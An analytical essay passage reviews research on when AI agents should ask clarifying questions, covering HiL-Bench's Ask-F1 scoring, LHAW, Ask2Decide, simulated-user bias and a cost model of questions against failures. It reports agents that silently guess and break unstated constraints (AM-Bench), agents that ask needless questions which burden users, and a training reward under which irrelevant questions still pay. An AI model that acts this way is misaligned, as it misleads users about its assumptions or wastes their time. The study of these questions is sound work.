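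Ten undergraduate research assistants, with two to four years of programming experience, compared 50 conversations in which an assistant asked questions with ones in which an ordinary model answered immediately. In 82% of cases they preferred the final answer from the assistant that asked questions for its precision and focus, and in 78% for how well it fitted the user's goal. They judged it more correct in 66% of cases and never less correct.

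This supports the idea that questions can improve code, but it isn't good evidence that programmers want to answer them. The raters read finished conversations in which a language model had played the user, so they didn't have to think of answers or wait the 133 seconds the assistant took on average to write its questions. The raters all had similar experience, so the study also can't show whether a beginner or a senior engineer would find the questions more useful.

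The advantage might be smaller with a better model. Darji and Lutellier used a small one, which explained in English what the unfinished function was for when the user wanted working code. A stronger model would probably have written usable code, which the user could correct.

The part of the system that decides whether a request is clear was right only 73% of the time, so it will sometimes ask about requests that were already clear. Darji and Lutellier consider such questions a minor problem, but nobody in their study had to answer one. The developer who complained about questions the repository could answer would probably disagree, as would the online shoppers who quit because the questions were irrelevant.

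## Whether the evidence supports the rule that benchmarks apply

Developers can't recruit hundreds of people to test every new model, so they mostly use benchmarks with simulated users to measure whether agents ask for missing information. The choice of tasks, the simulated user's replies and the scoring formula all reflect the standard that agents should ask when uncertain.

### How HiL-Bench scores an agent

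HiL-Bench, from April 2026, starts with 300 tasks that strong models could already do when they had all the information. Half involve changing a software project and half writing a database query. Trinh and colleagues had annotators create three to five gaps, called blockers, in each task by removing information, making it vague or adding a contradiction. One task, for example, asks for a count of "quick pit stops" without defining how short a quick stop is.

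The agent can ask questions through a tool called ask_human(), but a language model handles them instead of a human. The model compares each question with a list of the task's blockers. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns the exact missing information. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question".

The benchmark reports whether the agent solves the task in at least one of three attempts, and also how well it asks. The score for asking, Ask-F1, combines precision (the share of the agent's questions that target a blocker) with recall (the share of blockers that its questions resolve):

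Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Needless questions therefore lower the score. An agent that asks 50 questions and resolves four of five blockers has 80% recall but 8% precision, which gives an Ask-F1 of 14.5%.

However, Ask-F1 doesn't penalize a question that targets a blocker, and its penalties for irrelevant and missing questions don't depend on the stakes. Suppose a task has four blockers and the agent asks one good question about each. Adding an irrelevant question lowers its Ask-F1 from 100% to 89%, while leaving out one of the four lowers it to 86%. The two mistakes count almost equally, whether the missing detail causes an error that takes a minute to fix or one that ruins the whole result.

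Under the earlier rule, an assistant should ask when q × p × L > c. The design of Trinh and colleagues' tasks fixes all four quantities in advance.

- Every blocker has one correct answer, which the tool supplies to anyone who asks properly, so q is close to 1.
- The agent can't guess the answer or look it up. Trinh and colleagues kept a task only if models solved it at most 5% of the time without asking, so p is also close to 1. They rejected gaps that an experienced developer could fill with a common default.
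- A wrong guess makes the result wrong or unusable, so L is the value of the whole task.
- A relevant question is free, so c is zero.

HiL-Bench includes only tasks in which an agent should ask, so it can't be evidence that asking is right in general. Every task has at least three blockers, so an agent never earns credit for recognising that a request is complete and proceeding without asking.

Agents did badly at first. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks with complete information but 39% when it had to ask for what was missing. For the software tasks, the figures were 69% and 9%. Newer models do much better. In early December 2026, the leaderboard for the benchmark by Trinh and colleagues listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.7, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.3 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 38.3. As models get better at what the benchmark rewards, it matters more whether users want that behavior.

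### Benchmarks that allow for a guess

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) chose the tasks for *LHAW* differently. They deleted information from tasks in three existing benchmarks, then ran agents on the results to see how much each deletion hurt their performance. In 70 of the 285 tasks, the agents reliably worked out the missing detail themselves, so a good agent doesn't need to ask on those tasks.

LHAW also reports how much an agent improves per question. On one set of 100 tasks, the ability to ask raised the success rates of GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 32 percentage points each, but GPT-5.2 gained less than half as much per question. In another test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was either waiting to answer or a busy executive. It asked 266 questions in the first case and 124 in the second, and its gain in partial credit fell from 25.6 points to 16.7. Pu and colleagues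 didn't assign a value to the user's time, so these figures can't show which behaviour was better.

Other benchmarks also penalise some questions. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) counts asking as an error when the assistant should already have answered. *iPrefBench* (2026) separates the gaps that an agent can fill from the user's history from those that only the user can fill. It also describes an older benchmark, Ask-before-Plan, that penalises both missed and unnecessary questions. Benchmarks do rarely penalise necessary questions, or adjust the penalty for how serious a wrong guess would be. That is a fairer criticism than saying that they generally reward agents for asking as much as possible.

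### How real users differ from the tool

HiL-Bench's tool always has the answer to the agent's question, but a user may not. In the sweater-shopping study, all 25 participants needed examples or an explanation for at least one question. It is more reasonable to expect a user to have an answer about a business rule, which somebody has usually decided, than about a matter of taste. But the person using the agent may not be the one who decided the rule.

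The tool also always replies, whereas in one of Google's health studies only one participant in ten directly answered the assistant's questions. Without silent users, the benchmark can't distinguish an agent that would wait indefinitely from one that would state an assumption and carry on. ClarifyMT-Bench does include simulated users who refuse to answer, and it generally counts going ahead as the right response.

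In the online shopping experiment, people also answered between 12% and 17% of questions incorrectly. If errors were independent, then at the 12% rate, an agent that asked the right question about each of four blockers would get four correct answers only about 60% of the time. People may make fewer errors about a software project than about a product they have just read about, but the rate is unlikely to be zero. Some benchmarks now allow for such errors. ClarifyMT-Bench has users who contradict themselves or state falsehoods, and *UserSWE* (2026), a coding benchmark, has users who describe a problem vaguely or insist on a mistaken diagnosis. *UserSWE* bases the frequency of each type of user on real sessions.

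The tool also doesn't get tired or annoyed, whereas a third of the shoppers in one condition stopped because they were tired of answering. That burden might be acceptable if questions reliably improved the result, but *PersonaCUABench* (2026) suggests that simply making an agent ask doesn't do this. It required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question in each of 296 pairings of a task and a user persona. The share of cases with a question rose from 38% to 100%, and the average number of steps rose by a third. The average task completion score went from 0.434 to 0.421, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

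Finally, benchmarks score the agent's work without having a user check it. In daily life, the harm from a mistake depends on whether the user catches it, and in the smart-lock experiment, people were more likely to accept faults in things they had been asked about. Asking a question can therefore make the remaining mistakes more harmful, and this type of benchmark can't measure that effect.

### Comparing simulated users with people

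Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people take the simulated customer's place in 165 tasks from τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. They compared these conversations with those of 31 language models in the same role. The models were too cooperative, gave too much information at the start, and rarely objected when the agent made a mistake, so the agents succeeded more often. More capable models didn't reliably make more realistic users.

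The bias can also work against the agent. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that, in the shop tasks, tests with simulated users overstated agents' success on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones. An agent's success rate also varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the user. We therefore can't correct a benchmark score by subtracting a fixed amount for unrealistic users.

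The people in Zhou and colleagues' study followed a script about a fictional customer's needs. They could be terse or impatient, but none of them actually needed to change a flight. Someone with a real problem might be more willing to answer questions or more irritated by them.

### Ask2Decide and the value of a missing fact

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of how people and simulated users respond to an agent that lacks information. Its benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and assigning nurses. The agent receives a short request and some records. An operator, played by a person or a language model, has several facts that are missing from the records or recorded incorrectly.

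In one task, the agent plans rides for two vehicles. The records list 11:40 as the first vehicle's return deadline, but the operator knows that today's deadline is 10:00. The agent can learn this only by asking about that vehicle, because a general question such as "any other constraints?" gets no useful reply.

A computer program can find the best plan for each task, which lets Tang and colleagues calculate what a missing fact is worth. They give every plan a loss between 0, for the best possible plan, and 1, for a plan that nobody could carry out. For a particular fact, let A(x) be the loss of plan x if the fact is false and B(x) its loss if the fact is true. The value of finding out is

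Δ = min over all plans x of max(A(x), B(x)).

Δ is the loss that could still result from the safest plan if the agent doesn't know the fact. If the same plan is best either way, Δ is zero and asking can't improve the decision.

A fact can matter to the user without changing what the agent should do. In a task about blending ingredients for candy, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend stays the same, so the agent loses nothing by not asking about it. The true price of maltose does change the best blend, so it is worth asking about.

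The value of a question also depends on what the agent already knows. In the vehicle task, the earlier return time has a Δ of 0.353 for an agent that has only the records, but 0.007 for one that knows all the other missing facts. The request alone therefore does not determine whether a missing fact is relevant.

Many tasks also contain what Tang and colleagues call twins, which are facts that sound like an important one but concern something else and don't change the best plan. In the example, the second vehicle also has to return earlier than the records state, but this doesn't change the plan. An agent that asks about everything uncertain will ask about both vehicles. To ask only about the one that matters, it has to work out how each answer would affect its plan.

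### How people answered in Ask2Decide

Nineteen people played the operator in 79 sessions covering 22 of the tasks and wrote 321 replies to an agent based on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Because the participants weren't experts in scheduling, Tang and colleagues gave them written notes containing the missing facts, showed them whether each proposed plan met the true conditions, and let them ask for help finding the right note. The researchers told them to answer only questions about a specific object, such as a particular vehicle.

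Tang and colleagues compared these replies with those of an ordinary language model given the same notes and instructions. They then built a second simulated operator that imitated how often people rejected plans, gave hints or stated facts.

| Result in Tang and colleagues | People | Ordinary simulated operator | Calibrated simulated operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of a reply (characters) | 24.2 | 35.1 | 25.3 |
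| Missing facts given per reply | 1.36 | 1.24 | 1.41 |
| Omitted the correcting fact after a wrong plan | 43% | 7% | 48% |
| Final plan was the best possible | 82% | 83% | 77% |

In 43% of their replies to a wrong plan, people only rejected it or gave a hint, even though their notes contained the fact needed to correct it. The ordinary simulated operator omitted that fact only 7% of the time. An agent that relies on users to correct its assumptions may therefore look better in a simulation than it would with people.

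The instruction to answer only specific questions may have discouraged participants from volunteering the fact, so 43% could be too high for ordinary use. But the simulated operator had the same instruction, so this doesn't explain the difference between them. Real dispatchers would have more reason to help the agent get the routes right, but they would also be busier and wouldn't have the answers in front of them.

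The difference in replies had little effect on the final plans. The agent's first plans were unworkable 32.9% of the time with people and 48.5% of the time with the ordinary simulated operator. After up to two revisions, the figures were 7.6% and 6.1%. The simulated operator's answers hadn't led to better first plans, but its corrections probably helped the agent recover.

The calibrated operator was about twice as close to people's behaviour overall, but this comparison included replies from the nine participants whose behaviour Tang and colleagues had used to set up the operator. They also describe the benchmark as ongoing work, and 19 people is a small sample for simulating users in general.

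### Asking more without asking better

Tang and colleagues then tested four models on all 43 tasks with the calibrated operator.

| Model | Questions per task | First plan unworkable | Final plan unworkable | Important facts learned before first plan | Twins learned before first plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 42% | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 44% | 39% | 32% |
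| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 44% | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 58% | 3% | 0% |

When the models received all the facts at the start, only 5% to 28% of their plans were unworkable, so missing information caused most of the failures. This is good evidence that agents often need to ask. But the models learned important facts only slightly more often than twins, and on 17 of the largest tasks this difference disappeared. On those tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 11.2 questions per task and learned 37% of the important facts and 39% of the twins. Its problem was choosing which questions to ask, and a rule to ask when uncertain would not have helped it choose.

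Rejecting a bad plan sometimes worked as well as answering questions first. On the eight easiest tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had an average loss of 0.40 on its first plan and none on its last. Tang and colleagues use the first plan to judge how well an agent asks, because the agent learns from a rejection that something is wrong. They also told the agents that the first plan would take effect. If the plan were only a proposal that a dispatcher could reject in a few seconds, a wrong first attempt might take less of the dispatcher's time than several questions. Ask2Decide limits the operator to 15 messages but otherwise doesn't penalize agents for using the operator's time.

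### When the answer arrives

In long tasks, the value of an answer can depend on when the agent gets it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, May 2026) tested this with 84 of the LHAW tasks and over 6,000 runs. In the main experiment, the researchers gave the agent the missing information 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through its work, in a message that read as if the user had just remembered it. The agent couldn't ask questions in that experiment, and the study had no human users.

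The clearest results came from short tasks that require an agent to use several online tools.

| Share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts | Goal missing | Source of data missing |
|---|---|---|
| Never received the information | 40% | 33% |
| Received it at 10% | 78% | 46% |
| Received it at 30% | 50% | 36% |
| Received it at 50% | 44% | 36% |
| Received it at 70% | 39% | 32% |
| Received it at 90% | 39% | 25% |
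| Had it from the start | 80% | 57% |

An agent that didn't know what to produce needed to find out almost immediately. Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about inputs, such as which data to use, stays valuable until about halfway through the task. But when the agent received this information 30% or 50% of the way through, its success rate was only three percentage points higher than without it, which is weak support given the small number of tasks.

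The pattern also varied between benchmarks. In simulated office work, it made almost no difference when agents received information about the goal, partly because they seldom succeeded even with complete instructions. In software repair, the information still helped when it arrived 90% of the way through the task. Agents solved 71% of tasks with it and 46% without it. The software repair result contradicts the paper's more general statement that an answer after the halfway point is worse than none.

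They also let three models decide whether to ask, in 300 sessions with a simulated user. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. These models are no longer current, and newer ones may time their questions better.

Ask-F1 gives a relevant question the same credit whether the agent asks it at the start or the end. A late question may cause the agent to fail the task, which lowers its success rate, but neither measure counts the time the user wasted waiting. But agents can't ask everything at the start. When Trinh and colleagues stopped Claude Opus 4.6 from looking at the database before asking, the share of blockers it resolved fell from 61% to 11%. It seems best to settle the goal at the outset and ask about other gaps as they appear. Neither study measured how much worse it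 is for a person to get a question an hour into the work than in the first minute.

### Two agents and the price of a failure

An invented example shows how a benchmark can rank agents differently from the people who use them. Two agents each do the same number of tasks, 100. Agent A asks one question on every task and fails 20 of the 100. Agent B asks one question on 30 tasks and fails 26 of the 100. Each question takes the user one minute to answer.

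| Cost of one failure | Total cost with agent A | Total cost with agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 100 + 20 × 5 = 200 minutes | 30 + 26 × 5 = 160 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 100 + 20 × 20 = 500 minutes | 30 + 26 × 20 = 550 minutes |

Agent A's 70 extra questions prevent six failures, so they are worth asking only if a failure wastes more than 70/6 minutes, or about 11 minutes and 40 seconds. Ranking the agents by success rate would put A first in both cases, by 80% to 74%.

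Measuring the improvement per question doesn't solve the problem. Suppose either agent would fail 40 tasks if it couldn't ask. A's questions then prevent 0.2 failures each and B's about 0.47, so B ranks first on this measure even when a failure wastes 20 minutes. A benchmark has to assign weights to both questions and failures, or show the results for a range of weights.

The ranking can also change if questions make users even modestly less careful about checking. Suppose a failure takes 5 minutes of the user's time if they notice it and 20 if they don't. If users notice 38% of failures with either agent, A takes 386 minutes in total and B takes 402. In the smart-lock experiment, people described 38% of faults when they had answered no questions, but only 23% of those in a part that a question had covered. If we apply the lower figure to all of A's failures and the higher one to all of B's,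 A takes 431 minutes and B still takes 402. This assumption is the least favourable to A, because some of its mistakes would concern matters it hadn't asked about, where the lower figure may not apply.

### What the standard is good for

The best defence of the ask-when-uncertain standard is that it tests whether an agent notices missing information, an ability users are badly placed to judge. An agent needs this ability before it can decide whether to ask or guess.

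Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, show that a user who looks only at the finished work can easily miss an agent's silent guess. They made the goal, the context or the constraints vague or missing in 48 tasks, then ran five models with four harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. When the constraints were vague or missing, agents completed the task only 2.1 percentage points less often than with full instructions, but the share of runs that complied with the constraints fell by 73 points.

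Part of that drop occurs because the benchmark still penalises agents for breaking rules it has removed from their instructions. An agent can't be expected to know that a file is off limits if nobody has mentioned it, but users do forget to mention such things, and the harm is the same. Huang and colleagues also estimate that answering the questions agents did ask would mostly have helped them finish incomplete work, but would have left most of the broken constraints unresolved. The agents seem to have been worst at noticing missing instructions when the consequences were hardest to see.

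Ordinary user ratings would not reliably reveal this weakness. In the smart-lock experiment, most people failed to describe the faults even with the requirements on the screen. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) describes a related problem in how companies train models. People who compare single responses may prefer a complete answer based on a presumption over a clarifying question, because they never see what the question would have led to. Zhang, Knox and Choi suggest judging a question by the final answer that follows it, and they break ties in favour of answering directly. Some of the apparent dislike of questions may therefore come from asking people to judge too early.

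HiL-Bench's artificial conditions help test whether an agent notices gaps. Since nobody could guess the missing information, an agent that solves the task must have realised it needed to ask. This justifies using the scores to compare how well models recognise missing information and to identify those that tend to guess blindly. Even for this purpose, the scores are incomplete, because an agent that notices a gap and clearly states its assumption gets no more credit than one that guesses silently, although the user is better off.

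The same argument doesn't justify using the scores to decide which agent people would rather work with, or using them unadjusted as a training target. Trinh and colleagues trained a model with a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a blocker and a penalty of 0.1 for each one that didn't. A question therefore raises the reward on average if it has more than a 25% chance of targeting a blocker. The model also received a bonus for the share of blockers it found. In a task with four blockers, this lowers the threshold to about 15%, so asking would raise the reward on average even if five in six questions were irrelevant.

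Training on database queries also made the model ask better questions in software tasks, and vice versa. Trinh and colleagues see this as evidence that it learned a general skill. But all the test tasks had blockers too, so the results don't show whether the model would also ask more when a request is complete or a guess is harmless. The researchers could find out by adding such requests to the tests and counting every question about them as an error.
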